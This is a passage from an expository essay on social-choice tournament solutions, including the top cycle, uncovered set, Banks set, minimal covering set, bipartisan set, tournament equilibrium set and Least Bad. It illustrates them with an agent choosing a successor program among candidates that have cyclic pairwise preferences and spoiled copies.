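| 4th | F | A | A′ |
| 5th | C | A′ | B |

A, B and C form the usual cycle. A′ beats B on speed and running cost, so it reaches C and A through B. F beats only A′, on accuracy and running cost, but it reaches the others through A′. The top cycle contains all five. Brandt and colleagues note that it may include *Pareto-dominated* candidates. A candidate is Pareto-dominated if there is an alternative that every voter ranks above it or, in this case, that is better on every criterion.

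Brandt and Lederer call this the main disadvantage of the top cycle but think it tolerable in elections. When there are many voters, they are unlikely to all prefer one candidate to another, and most real elections have a candidate who beats everyone else and is therefore the only member of the top cycle. The disadvantage is harder to tolerate when an agent chooses its successor. The agent may judge by only a few criteria, and if it can write a program, it can usually also write a slower and less accurate version, so a menu of everything it could become would contain many such copies.

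Brandt and Lederer also discuss removing the Pareto-dominated candidates first and then taking the top cycle of the rest. In the example, this removes A′. F then loses to every other remaining candidate, so the top cycle is A, B and C. The order matters, because an agent that took the top cycle first and then removed A′ would keep F, even though F beats only A′.

This repair works if the agent knows how the candidates rank on each criterion. An agent with only pairwise preferences cannot apply it directly, because "A beats A′" looks the same as "A beats B". It would have to compare how A and A′ each do against all the other candidates. This is the idea of covering, which is used to define the uncovered set.

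Heitzig's defence does not justify keeping A′ in the choice set either. A chain of defeats leads from A′ through B and C to A, but the two reasons for accepting such a chain as a reply to A's defeat of A′ are weaker here. First, rejecting A′ because A beats it does not commit the agent to rejecting A, B and C, unless every pairwise defeat has to count equally. Second, A beats both A′ and everything A′ beats. The defence is more convincing for A, B and C, because none of them has this advantage over another.

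A defender could adopt Herlitz's modest reading, on which the Schwartz set only identifies options to avoid. The agent could then still reject A′ on other grounds. This is consistent, but it makes the rule a preliminary filter, and the agent still needs some principle for removing a candidate that it has a plain reason not to choose.

Accepting A′ does have one advantage when choices come in stages. Ahmed's *Rational choice* requires that any outcome an agent may reach through a sequence of decisions be one it would have chosen directly from the full menu of possible outcomes. An agent that accepts A′ from that menu meets the requirement even if a series of trades leaves it with A′.

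### What the characterisations prove

Several theorems show that the top cycle is the only rule with certain properties. They support its use by a single agent only to the extent that the agent has reason to want those properties.

Brandt and Lederer consider voting rules that depend only on the margins by which candidates beat each other. They prove that the top cycle is the only such rule that satisfies three conditions:

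- No voter can obtain a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.
- Every non-empty set of candidates is the result for some collection of rankings.
- Replacing each voter with the same number of identical copies leaves the result unchanged.

The first condition depends on when a voter prefers one set of winners to another. Brandt and Lederer use a cautious definition from Fishburn, under which a voter prefers set X to set Y if they prefer everything X adds to everything in Y, and everything in X to everything in Y that X leaves out. Many pairs of sets are incomparable under this definition, so the condition rules out fewer manipulations than it would under a less cautious one, but most familiar voting rules still fail it.

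They also prove a more general result, in which the second condition requires only that each candidate can win alone, and the rule must ignore the candidates' names. The rules that resist misreporting under these conditions always return a dominant set, though not necessarily the smallest one. These rules must also be *robust*, which means that if the set chosen in one election is dominant in another, the rule chooses nothing outside that set in the second election. All these rules can choose Pareto-dominated candidates.

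This drawback may be acceptable in an election. But an agent that weighs its own criteria, such as speed and accuracy, has little use for the first condition, because it has no voters who might misreport their preferences to get a successor they like. The condition would matter if the agent relied on advisers or separate programs with aims of their own. Even then, removing the Pareto-dominated candidates before taking the top cycle also resists misreporting. The theorem excludes that rule only because the rule uses more information than the margins.

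*Weakened WARP and top-cycle choice rules* (Ehlers and Sprumont, 2008) concerns one decision maker's choices from different menus, so it is closer to the situation of a single agent. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) is a standard test of consistency. If an agent accepts X from a menu that contains Y, then whenever it accepts Y from a menu that contains X, it must accept X too. The top cycle fails this test, because an agent that uses it accepts B from {A, B, C} but accepts only A from {A, B}.

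Ehlers and Sprumont replace WARP with a weaker axiom, under which an agent that accepts X and rejects Y on one menu must never accept Y and reject X on another. The top cycle satisfies this axiom because an agent using it accepts X and rejects Y only if X beats Y, and the reverse choice would require Y to beat X.

They show that an agent obeys the weaker axiom exactly when its choices follow from one fixed relation, "at least as good as", that compares every pair of candidates. From each menu, the agent accepts some candidate and every other candidate that reaches it through a chain of these comparisons. The cut-off can lie anywhere, so an agent that always accepts the whole menu also qualifies. With some further simple axioms, the agent must always choose the top cycle of one fixed tournament. *Top-Cycle Rationalizability* (Sprumont and Ehlers, 2005), an earlier paper, gives necessary and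 sufficient conditions for this, so an observer who saw an agent's choices from every menu could tell whether they came from the top cycle.

From the pair {A′, B}, an agent that follows its preferences accepts A′ and rejects B. Even under the weaker axiom, it must then accept A′, the spoiled copy, from the full menu if it accepts B. One could defend accepting B and rejecting A′ by pointing out that A is on the full menu but not in the pair. When A is unavailable, A′ is the only way to get most of what A offers, so the agent has reason to take it over B. When A is available, the agent has no reason to take A′, while B still beats C.

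## How does the uncovered set choose?

The uncovered set excludes A′, the spoiled copy, because A beats both A′ and everything that A′ beats. It excludes a candidate only when some other candidate is related to it in this way.

### Covering

X *covers* Y when X beats Y and everything that Y beats. The *uncovered set* consists of the candidates that no other candidate covers. Brandt and colleagues credit Fishburn (1977) and Miller (1980) with proposing it independently, and trace the idea to work in game theory by Gillies in 1959.

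To find the uncovered set of the four-candidate menu, take each pairwise preference and ask whether the winner also beats everything the loser beats:

| Preference | Does the winner cover the loser? |
|---|---|
| A over B | No, because B beats C and A does not |
| B over C | No, because C beats A and B does not |
| C over A | No, because A beats B and C does not |
| A′ over B | No, because B beats C and A′ does not |
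| C over A′ | No, because A′ beats B and C does not |
| A over A′ | Yes, because A′ beats only B, and A beats B too |

A covers A′, and A, B and C remain. *Money-Pump Arguments* reaches the same result with what it calls the Uncovered-Choice Rule.

The result depends on the agent preferring C to A′ as well as to A. If the agent preferred A′ to C, A′ would beat something that A doesn't, so A would no longer cover A′. But the defect would then have turned a loss into a win, which would be strange for a needless defect. As long as defects never do this, a candidate covers every spoiled version of itself that it beats. Unlike with the top cycle, the size of the defect makes no difference.

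The uncovered set also works on the menu of five successors compared on speed, accuracy and running cost. A covers A′, and it also covers F, because F beats only A′. This leaves the agent with A, B and C without rechecking the criteria. The method works for any preferences that come from counting criteria. If X is better than Y on every criterion, then X ranks above Z on every criterion where Y does, so X beats everything Y beats. Brandt and colleagues report the stronger result that any tournament solution that never accepts a Pareto-dominated candidate must always choose from within the uncovered set.

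### Why some candidate always remains

Unlike "beats", covering cannot form a cycle. Suppose X covers Y and Y covers Z. Then Y beats Z, and X beats everything Y beats, so X beats Z. Y also beats everything Z beats, so X does too. Therefore X covers Z, which makes covering transitive.

Suppose an agent starts with any candidate and, whenever another candidate covers its current one, moves to that one. It can never return to a candidate it has left, because by transitivity that candidate would cover itself, and nothing beats itself. The menu is finite, so the agent must stop at a candidate that no other covers. If the agent has moved at all, this last candidate also covers the first, by transitivity. An agent that rejects a candidate can therefore always name an acceptable one that covers it.

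The agent can find one uncovered candidate by counting wins. If X covers Y, X beats Y and every candidate Y beats, so X has more wins than Y. A candidate with the most wins is therefore always uncovered. When one candidate beats all the others, it covers them all and is the only uncovered candidate.

### Two steps instead of any number

In a tournament, a candidate is uncovered exactly when it reaches every other candidate in at most two "beats" steps. A candidate X reaches everyone it beats in one step, so only a candidate Y that beats X needs checking. If Y does not cover X, then X beats some Z that Y does not beat. One of Y and Z must beat the other, so Z beats Y, and X reaches Y through Z. Conversely, if X beats some Z that beats Y, then Y does not beat everything X beats, so Y does not cover X.

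The shortest chains on the four-candidate menu have these lengths:

| From | To A | To B | To C | To A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | – | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| A′ | 3 | 1 | 2 | – |

A′ needs three steps to reach A, through B and C. The top cycle allows chains of any length, so it includes A′. It also includes every uncovered candidate, because an uncovered candidate reaches every other within two steps.

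*Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2020) also considers the rules in between, which accept the candidates that can reach every other candidate in at most *k* steps. These candidates are called *k*-kings, so the uncovered candidates are the 2-kings. On this menu, allowing a third step lets A′ back in.

The two-step form also makes the uncovered set quick to compute. The pairwise results are put in a matrix, with a 1 wherever the row candidate beats the column candidate and a 0 elsewhere. Squaring this matrix gives the number of two-step chains between each pair. A candidate is uncovered if, for every other candidate, its row has a non-zero entry in at least one of the two matrices. With *n* candidates, the computation time grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.38, compared with *n* squared for the top cycle.

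### Why a single agent might reject covered candidates

A single agent has reason to reject covered candidates because, if X covers Y, any reason its pairwise preferences give for choosing Y is also a reason for choosing X. A′, for example, beats only B, and A beats B as well.

If X covers Y in a tournament, then everything that beats X also beats Y. If some Z beat X but lost to Y, then X would also have to beat Z, because X beats everything Y beats, and that is a contradiction. So A′ loses to everything that beats A, and also to A itself.

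This matters for the dispute over the no-beaten-option principle. Opponents of the principle say that the preference for C over A cannot be decisive, because an equally strong objection applies to every alternative. That defence doesn't work for A′ when the objection is that A is preferred to it. C beats A, but C beats A′ too. Someone can therefore give up the principle for A, B and C and still reject A′.

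One objection, drawn from Daniel Muñoz's case of two cookies, is that beating a third option is no reason to choose something. Suppose a plate holds two cookies and a stale cracker. The first cookie is better than the cracker, but that seems to be no reason to take it instead of the second cookie. If so, the fact that A′ beats B was never a reason to choose A′.

This objection doesn't help A′, which now has even less in its favor compared with A. It is a bigger problem for A, B and C. The uncovered set keeps A, even though C beats it, because A beats B, whereas C does not. If beating B gives the agent no reason to choose A, then its only basis for comparing A with C is its preference for C. The same applies to the other two pairs, so the agent is left with the no-beaten-option principle.

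But even if A's win over B is not a reason for choosing A, it can still answer the objection that C beats A, as it did in the defence of the top cycle. It can do so because B beats C. The cracker beats neither cookie, so a win over it can't answer such an objection, and the uncovered set gives that win no weight. If the second cookie is better than the first and both are better than the cracker, the second covers the first.

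This reply defends the rule against the cookie case, but it shows only that C's objection need not be decisive. Someone who thinks a rational choice needs positive support, not just answers to objections, will still find A unsupported.

Another description of the uncovered set, which Brandt and colleagues also mention, does without reasons for and against. Instead of asking which candidates can answer their rivals, the agent can ask how much of the menu it has to set aside before something is best:

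- A is best among A, B and A′.
- C is best among A, C and A′.
- B is best among B and C.

Adding one or more of the missing candidates to any of these groups leaves no best candidate. A′ is best only when it is alone or paired with B, and in either case adding A makes A the best. In general, a candidate is uncovered if it is best in some part of the menu and every larger part containing that one has no best candidate. An agent that still wants to choose the best, and sets aside as little as it can to do so, therefore ends up with the uncovered set.

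The agent may also have got some of its comparisons wrong. Brill and colleagues define the *margin of victory* of an accepted candidate as the smallest number of pairwise preferences that must be reversed for the rule to reject it. For a rejected candidate, the margin is minus the smallest number of reversals that would make the rule accept it. On the four-candidate menu, A has a margin of 1, since reversing the preference for B over C would make C best. A′ has a margin of −1, since the rule would accept A′ if the preference for A over A′ were reversed.

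Brill and colleagues think that covering is a strong reason to prefer the candidate that covers the other. They prove that the covering candidate's margin is never smaller than the other's, for both the top cycle and the uncovered set. The margins can be equal, though. If X beats Y and Z, and Y beats Z, only X is acceptable, but reversing a single result can make either Y or Z acceptable, even though Y covers Z. Margins therefore cannot replace covering as a test.

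### Many variants of one program

Covering is also useful when the menu contains several versions of the same successor. Call a set of candidates a *group* if every candidate outside it either beats all its members or loses to all of them. A and A′ form a group on the four-candidate menu, because both beat B and both lose to C. A rule is *composition consistent* if its choice always agrees with the following procedure:

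1. Divide the menu into groups, where a candidate may be a group by itself.
2. Treat each group as one candidate and apply the rule to the groups.
3. Apply the rule again inside each group it has chosen, and accept the results.

Grouping A and A′ turns the menu into the three-candidate cycle, so a neutral rule has to accept all three groups. The agent prefers A to A′, so a rule that follows that preference accepts only A from their group. The procedure gives A, B and C, the same candidates the uncovered set accepts. The top cycle also accepts A′, so it is not composition consistent.

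The difference comes from the length of the chains. If one member of a group loses to another, it can't reach that member in two steps through an outsider, because any outsider it beats also loses to the other member. An uncovered candidate must therefore be uncovered within its own group. If an outsider beats the whole group, any two-step chain from a member to that outsider must pass through a third group, so it is also a two-step chain when each group counts as one candidate. The uncovered set therefore always agrees with the procedure. A three-step chain can leave the group and return, as the chain from A′ through B and C to A does.

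The top cycle does satisfy a weaker condition. If only the preferences inside a group change, the rule still accepts the same candidates from outside the group, and it doesn't switch between accepting some member of the group and accepting none. It treats A and A′ correctly as a group, but it can't choose properly between them, since it would accept both even if A′ beat A.

Suppose an agent writes a thousand slightly different variants of A, all of which beat B and lose to C, and can rank them from best to worst. The uncovered set then accepts B, C and the best variant, while the top cycle accepts every candidate on the menu. Composition consistency also ensures that adding variants of A does not count for or against B and C. Choosing the candidates with the most wins lacks this protection. On the four-candidate menu, A and C have two wins each and B has one, so B would be excluded only because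 A and C also beat the spoiled copy of A.

Brandt and colleagues point out that using groups can also reduce computation. Finding the smallest useful division takes linear time, and a composition-consistent rule can then deal with each group separately.

Real variants may not fit this pattern. If one of the thousand beat C, it would no longer belong to the group, and it might deserve its place on the menu. Covering is less demanding than group membership, since A can still cover a variant that has fewer wins than A. But A cannot cover a variant that beats even one option that beats A, however poor the variant is otherwise.

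### When the agent has no preference

Outside tournaments, the different definitions of covering are no longer equivalent. Brandt and colleagues cite a 2013 survey by Duggan that compares several versions. Four of them appear below, with the candidates each leaves on two small menus. In the first menu, A beats A′, and the agent has no preference between D and either of them. In the second, E beats F and F beats G, but the agent has no preference between E and G.

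| Version | X covers Y when X beats Y and | From A, A′, D | From E, F, G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downward | X beats everything Y beats | A, D | E, F |
| Upward | everything that beats X beats Y | A, D | E, G |
| McKelvey | both of these hold | A, D | E, F, G |
| Deep | X beats everything that does not beat Y | A, A′, D | E, F, G |

All four relations are transitive, so each version always leaves at least one candidate.

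The downward version is closest to the idea that anything that counts in favor of Y also counts in favor of X, and *Money-Pump Arguments* words its rule this way. It keeps F, because F beats G and E doesn't. The upward version compares what beats each candidate. Nothing beats E, so E covers F. But F does not cover G, because E beats F and not G. Both versions keep E, but the downward version also keeps F, while the upward version keeps G instead. This could not happen in a tournament, because there each test implies the other.

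McKelvey covering rejects a candidate only when both tests reject it. This seems sensible for an agent that has compared the candidates carefully and found some pairs incomparable. It rejects A′ from the first menu but no candidate from the second, where the case for rejecting F or G depends on which test one trusts. The drawback is that it accepts F and G even though E is the only unbeaten candidate.

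Of the versions Duggan considered, deep covering leaves the largest set. It is the right version for an agent that has not finished comparing candidates because, as Brandt and colleagues note, it keeps every candidate that is uncovered under some way of filling in the missing preferences. The Smith set likewise keeps every candidate that is in the top cycle under some way of filling them in. On the first menu, the agent might find that it prefers D to A and A′ to D. That would complete a cycle of three, so deep covering keeps A′.

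An agent that knows A′ is a spoiled copy of A can rule this out, because it knows that D will compare the same way with both. If D beats both, D is best, and if both beat D, A is best. A′ is covered in either case. An agent that fills in its missing preferences should therefore consider only the ways of filling them in that fit what it already knows about the candidates. Deep covering by itself does not apply this restriction.

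### Applying the rule to its own result

Even in a tournament, using the uncovered set once may not remove everything that it would remove on a second pass. Brandt and colleagues give a five-candidate example, which looks like this with different letters:

| Candidate | Beats |
|---|---|
| A | B, D |
| B | C, E |
| C | A, D, E |
| D | B, E |
| E | A |

D compares with A, B and C exactly as A′ did, but D also beats E, and A does not. C covers E, since E beats only A and C beats A too. No other candidate is covered, so the uncovered set is A, B, C and D. If the agent treats those four as a new menu, D's win over E no longer counts, so A covers D and only A, B and C remain.

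D survives the first pass because it beats E, which beats A, although the agent has a clear reason not to choose E. The cookie objection is harder to dismiss here. D's win over E is relevant to its loss to A, unlike the earlier win over the cracker. But if C's advantage over E is enough to exclude E, it is odd that E should decide whether D is acceptable. A defender of the single pass can reply that ruling out E as a choice does not cancel the preference for E over A. That is true, but A beats B, which beats E, and the agent accepts B, whereas D does not beat any acceptable candidate that beats A.

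Repeating the rule until nothing changes gives the *ultimate uncovered set*. Vartiainen derives it from a model of an agent that deliberates by moving from option to option. The options on which such an agent can settle form what he calls a *consistent choice set*. Whenever any candidate Y beats a member X of this set, another member Z loses to X and beats Y. This is the two-step answer again, except that the middle candidate must also be in the set. The ultimate uncovered set is the largest set that meets this condition. In the example, A, B and C meet it, but adding D would break it.

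So there is a good case for treating the uncovered set as a shortlist, at least when a second pass would shorten it. But repeating the rule may lose a useful property. The uncovered set is *monotonic*, which means that an accepted candidate stays accepted if it comes to beat one more rival and nothing else changes. Brandt and colleagues warn that rules made by repetition often lack this property, so an improvement to a successor could cause the agent to reject it. A narrower rule called the minimal covering set is one alternative that a second pass leaves unchanged. Heitzig shows more generally that choice rules satisfying two weak conditions can be made both composition consistent and stable under repetition.

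## Which rules choose more narrowly, and what do they require?

In the five-candidate example, the uncovered set keeps D only because D beats E, a candidate that the rule excludes. Several other rules are designed to keep fewer candidates. Some apply a stricter test to the same pairwise preferences, which often takes more computation. Others also use how strongly the agent prefers one candidate to another, which a tournament does not include.

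### Counting wins

The *Copeland set* contains the candidates with the most wins. It always lies inside the uncovered set, and an agent can compute it in linear time. Brandt and colleagues point out that it also contains the candidates that become best after the fewest reversals of pairwise preferences. On the menu of A, B, C and A′, A needs only its loss to C reversed, and C needs only its loss to B reversed. B and A′ need two reversals each. An agent that suspects it has made a few mistaken comparisons might therefore want to choose from the Copeland set.

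However, adding defective variants can change which of the original candidates the rule keeps. It keeps A, B and C when they are the only candidates, but drops B when A′ is added. If B′, a spoiled copy of B, is added too, only A remains, because it beats A′, B and B′ while no other candidate has more than two wins. An agent that can write programs can produce such copies at will, and its choice would depend on which ones it happened to list.

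The *Slater set* has the same weakness, which matters for an agent that wants to repair its preferences. It contains the candidates at the top of the rankings that reverse the fewest pairwise preferences. For A, B and C, three rankings reverse one preference each, and each has a different candidate at the top, so the set contains all three. With the spoiled copy A′ on the menu, there are three cycles: one through A, B and C, one through A′, B and C, and one through all four candidates. Only the preference for B over C is common to all three, so reversing it is the only way to break every cycle with a single change. The resulting ranking is C, A, A′, B, so the set contains only C. Adding A′ therefore leaves the agent with one smallest repair instead of three.

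The *Markov set* also selects only C. Suppose the agent keeps receiving offers to become another candidate, drawn at random from the menu, and accepts whenever it prefers the offer to its current form. The Markov set contains the candidate or candidates that the agent spends the most time as in the long run. Here it spends 40% of its time as C, 30% as A, 20% as B and 10% as A′. Without A′, it would spend equal time as A, B and C.

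### The Banks set

In Brandt (2008), *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, the uncovered set and the Banks set are two versions of one idea. A candidate is uncovered if it is best among those left after the agent sets aside as little of the menu as it can. The *Banks set* also requires the remaining part to be *ordered*, meaning that it contains no cycle, so the agent can rank all of it from top to bottom. A candidate belongs to the Banks set if it is at the top of an ordered part and no other candidate beats every member of that part.

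On the four-candidate menu, the groups that showed A, B and C to be uncovered contain no cycles, so the Banks set is also A, B and C. The two rules can differ on larger menus. Brandt and colleagues give a seven-candidate example:

| Candidate | Beats |
|---|---|
| A | B, D, F, G |
| B | C, D, E, G |
| C | A, D, E, F |
| D | E, F, G |
| E | A, F |
| F | B, G |
| G | C, E |

D loses to A, B and C, but it beats E, which beats A, as well as F, which beats B, and G, which beats C. D is therefore uncovered. To put D in the Banks set, an ordered part with D at the top would have to include E, F and G, since each beats a different one of the three that beat D. But E beats F, F beats G and G beats E, so no ordered part contains all three. D is therefore not in the Banks set, which is A, B and C. A needs only G below it, because A beats G, and G beats both C and E, the two that beat A.

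This test suits an agent that wants to defend its choice with a single ranking that has the chosen candidate at the top. Someone who only wants an answer to each objection can ask why the answers should fit into one ranking, when the agent won't choose E, F or G anyway. The Banks set also still includes D on the earlier five-candidate menu, because D beats B and E, B beats E, and neither A nor C beats all three.

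Deciding whether a given candidate belongs to the Banks set is *NP-complete*, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the number of candidates) unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding one member is much easier. The agent goes through the candidates in any order, adding each one to a list only if it beats everything already there. The last candidate added is in the Banks set because it beats everything else on the list, and no candidate beats the whole list, since the agent would have added any that did. In the order B, A′, A, C, the agent adds B, A′ and A, then skips C, which loses to B, and ends with A.

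An agent needs only one successor, so the difficulty of listing the whole set may not matter to it. The difficulty does matter if the agent wants to know whether a particular candidate is acceptable, for example whether it may stay as it is.

### The minimal covering set

The minimal covering set removes D from the five-candidate menu. It is based on the principle, which Brandt traces to von Neumann and Morgenstern, that an objection to a candidate matters only if it comes from an acceptable candidate. A *covering set* is a set of candidates where any outsider that joined would be covered by a member on the resulting menu. The *minimal covering set* is the smallest such set. Dutta proved in 1988 that every tournament has exactly one minimal covering set.

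On the five-candidate menu, A, B and C form a covering set:

- If D joins them, it beats only B. A beats both D and B, so A covers D.
- If E joins them, it beats only A. C beats both E and A, so C covers E.

No smaller set works. If the set contained only A and B, for example, C would be uncovered and have to join, because C beats A and B does not beat A. The minimal covering set is therefore A, B and C. D's win over E does not help D, since E is never present when the agent tests D.

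Taking the uncovered set repeatedly until nothing changes gives the same result here. In general, the minimal covering set lies inside the set this repetition produces. The minimal covering set is monotonic and can be computed in polynomial time. It mainly requires ignoring wins over rejected candidates. Anyone who thinks that D's win over E still answers A's objection will find the rule too narrow.

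### The bipartisan set

The *bipartisan set* comes from a game in which two players each secretly name a candidate from the menu. The player whose candidate beats the other's wins a point from the opponent, and neither wins anything if both name the same candidate. For every tournament, this game has exactly one optimal strategy, a way of randomising that does not lose on average against any opponent. The bipartisan set consists of the candidates that this strategy plays with positive probability.

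With A, B and C, the game is rock, paper, scissors, and the optimal strategy plays each with probability 1/3. An opponent who names A′ against this strategy loses to A and C and beats only B, and so loses a third of a point on average. The optimal strategy therefore stays the same and never plays A′.

A single agent has no opponent, but it can treat the strategy as a lottery over successors. For any candidate Y, the lottery is at least as likely to pick a successor the agent prefers to Y as one it likes less than Y. If the agent compares lotteries by these probabilities, a lottery can be unbeaten even when no single candidate is. But once the lottery has picked a successor, the agent will again prefer a different one.

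The probabilities do not measure how good the candidates are. If A is replaced with three variants that form a cycle among themselves, and all three beat B and lose to C, each variant has a probability of 1/9, while B and C keep 1/3 each. The variants have lower probabilities only because they share A's place in the larger cycle. The bipartisan set is monotonic, but Brandt and colleagues warn that a rule accepting only the most probable candidates would not be. An agent can find the bipartisan set in polynomial time by solving a system of linear inequalities.

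### The tournament equilibrium set

In 1990, Schwartz proposed a rule that distinguishes serious defeats from unimportant ones. A candidate's *serious challengers* are those the rule itself accepts when applied only to the candidates that beat that candidate. This definition is not circular, because no candidate beats itself, so each application of the rule is to a smaller menu.

| Candidate | Beaten by | Serious challenger |
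|---|---|---|
| A | C | C |
| B | A, A′ | A |
| C | B | B |
| A′ | A, C | C |

A set is *retentive* if it contains the serious challengers of all its members. The *tournament equilibrium set* is the union of all retentive sets that contain no smaller retentive set. A's serious challenger is C, C's is B, and B's is A, so A, B and C form a retentive set, which leaves out A′. Although A′ also beats B, it is not a serious challenger to B because A beats both of them.

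The agent can start from any rule for picking serious challengers. For example, if it counts every candidate that beats Y as a serious challenger of Y, the smallest retentive set is the top cycle. The agent can then use the top cycle to pick the serious challengers and repeat the construction. Brandt, Brill and colleagues prove in *Minimal Retentive Sets in Tournaments* that this process ends at the tournament equilibrium set, whichever rule it starts from.

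Schwartz conjectured that every tournament has only one smallest retentive set, and the rule's behaviour depends partly on whether this is true. The conjecture is false, and the rule is not monotonic, although failures seem to be rare. The conjecture holds for up to 14 candidates, and the first explicit counterexample has 24 (Dickey and Terzoglou 2026, *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*).

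They also prove that deciding whether a given candidate belongs to the set is *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. But the agent can find one member of the set in quadratic time if some candidate on the menu loses to at most four others, which is true of every menu of up to ten candidates. Whether a fast method exists for all menus is still unknown.

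### How the rules fit together

In each line below, every candidate accepted by one rule is also accepted by the rules to its right:

- bipartisan ⊆ minimal covering ⊆ uncovered ⊆ top cycle
- tournament equilibrium ⊆ Banks ⊆ uncovered ⊆ top cycle
- Copeland ⊆ uncovered ⊆ top cycle

All five of the main rules reject A′ from the four-candidate menu, as any rule inside the uncovered set must. They differ over B, over the five-candidate menu with D and E, and over how hard it is to test a given candidate:

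| Rule | From A, B, C, A′ | From A, B, C, D, E | Testing one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A, C | C | Linear time |
| Banks | A, B, C | A, B, C, D | NP-complete |
| Minimal covering | A, B, C | A, B, C | Polynomial time |
| Bipartisan | A, B, C | A, B, C | Polynomial time |
| Tournament equilibrium | A, B, C | A, B, C | PSPACE-complete |

An agent unsure which rule to trust cannot always choose a candidate that several rules accept, because there may be none. Brandt and Grundbacher (2023), in *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, construct a tournament of 36 candidates in which the bipartisan set has 9 members and the Banks set consists of the other 27.

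Each of the 9 beats four of the others in its group and loses to the other four. Each of the 27 beats four of the 9 and loses to five. A lottery that gives each of the 9 an equal chance is therefore unbeaten, and none of the 27 does well enough against it to enter the bipartisan set. But the largest ordered parts of the group of 9 have four members. There are 27 such parts, and a different outsider beats all four members of each one. Brandt and Grundbacher arrange the remaining preferences so that adding outsiders to an ordered part never protects a member of the 9 at its top. Therefore, none of the 9 belongs to the Banks set.

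Counting wins favours the bipartisan set in this case, since its members have 19 wins each and the others have 17. The tournament equilibrium set lies inside the Banks set, so it shares no member with the bipartisan set either. However, the Banks set and the minimal covering set always share at least one candidate. An agent that wants its successor to satisfy two narrow rules could choose a candidate that is in both of these sets.

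### Fred and Patricia

None of these rules can narrow the choice when A, B and C are the only options. In his thesis, Williamson uses two characters to argue that accepting all three is sometimes a mistake. Fred's preferences among three fruits form a symmetric cycle. Patricia's preferences also form a cycle of three, but one of her options is far worse than the option that beats it. Neutral rules that use only which option beats which must treat the two cases alike, so they accept all three options in both.

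Williamson's own rule, *Least Bad*, does distinguish them. It looks at the worst defeat each option suffers and accepts the options for which that defeat is smallest. He gives Patricia's preferences strengths of 10, 10 and 100. With A as the option that loses badly, her defeats are:

| Option | Loses to | Strength of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 100 |
| B | A | 10 |
| C | B | 10 |

Least Bad rejects A and accepts B and C. Fred's three defeats are equally strong, so it accepts all three of his options.

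The same reasoning applies to tournament rules only if someone supplies the missing strengths, which is easy in some earlier examples. In Baumann's lunch example, spaghetti beats pizza by 0.299, veal beats spaghetti by 0.299, and pizza beats veal by only 0.199. If those numbers measure strength, Least Bad recommends the veal. In Brown's rescue case, saving one life presumably outweighs preventing a million broken toes by a wide margin, while the other two comparisons are closer. Least Bad would then forbid preventing the broken toes even when the agent could also prevent the lost legs. The top cycle permits preventing the broken toes in that case, which was the most implausible result of Brown's rule.

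Least Bad also handles spoiled copies well. Suppose that a defect never strengthens a candidate's wins or weakens its defeats. Adding A′ then leaves the worst defeats of A, B and C unchanged, because A′ beats B no more strongly than A does. A′ also loses to C at least as badly as A does, so it can be acceptable only if A is acceptable and the worst defeat of A′ is no worse than that of A. The uncovered set would reject A′ even in that case.

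### Strengths without a utility function

Least Bad needs preference strengths that the agent can compare. In elections, the size of a majority can serve as the strength, and Fischer, Hudry and Niedermeier, in *Weighted tournament solutions*, discuss rules that use it. A single agent needs some other measure. Differences in utility would be the obvious one, but an agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function. If the strengths were utility differences, they would cancel out around the cycle:

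(u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C)) + (u(C) − u(A)) = 0

Patricia's strengths add up to 120.

Fishburn's *skew-symmetric bilinear* (SSB) theory offers a replacement. It assigns a number φ(p, q) to each pair of options or lotteries, and the agent prefers p to q exactly when the number is positive. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* states the two conditions behind the name. Skew-symmetry means that φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), so swapping the options changes the number's sign but not its size. Bilinearity means that the number for a lottery against any alternative is the average of the numbers for its possible results against that alternative, weighted by their probabilities. According to *SSB utility theory* (1984), the theory drops the transitivity and independence axioms of expected utility theory but keeps others, such as continuity. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for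 Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) extends it to choices whose results depend on uncertain events.

The numbers are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant. It is therefore meaningful to call one of Patricia's preferences ten times as strong as another, and choices between lotteries can reveal this. Offer her A for certain, or a lottery that gives B with probability r and C otherwise. She prefers A to B with strength 10 and C to A with strength 100, so the value of the lottery against A is:

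−10r + 100(1 − r)

This is zero when r = 10/11. If she is indifferent at exactly that point, her preference for C over A is ten times as strong as her preference for A over B. Least Bad requires less information, because it depends only on which defeat is larger.

The theory also yields an unbeaten lottery for Patricia, which gives B with probability 5/6 and A and C with probability 1/12 each. Against A, for example, it gains 100 × 1/12 from C and loses 10 × 5/6 from B, and these cancel out. The strengths shift most of the probability to B, but A and C keep some, so a version of the bipartisan set that used these strengths would still accept all three options. Using strengths therefore does not by itself exclude A, which Patricia finds much worse than C.

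The main assumption is that the agent's preferences over lotteries fit the theory. An agent that prefers whichever successor wins on two of three criteria has complete pairwise preferences, but that method doesn't determine how strong they are. The agent would need to form further preferences to use Least Bad.

### Where Least Bad goes wrong

Least Bad ignores whether a candidate can answer the objections to it. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which every preference has strength 100, and D loses to each of them with strength 1. Least Bad accepts only D, because its worst defeat is the smallest, even though the other three all cover it. The Kramer–Simpson voting rule similarly elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. De Donder, Le Breton and Truchon (2000) report in *Choosing from a weighted tournament* that this rule's choices can all lie outside the top cycle.

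A defender can say that D is the only choice the agent will not strongly wish to exchange. An agent that takes A will strongly prefer C, but one that takes D will only slightly prefer any of the others. Covering may also be too crude when the strengths of the preferences are known. De Donder and colleagues examine a version of the uncovered set in which X covers Y only if X does at least as well as Y against every candidate, measured by strength of preference. A does not cover D under this definition, because A loses to C by 100 and D loses to C by only 1. They prove that this version includes every candidate in the ordinary uncovered set, and sometimes more, and that it always shares a member with the Kramer–Simpson choices.

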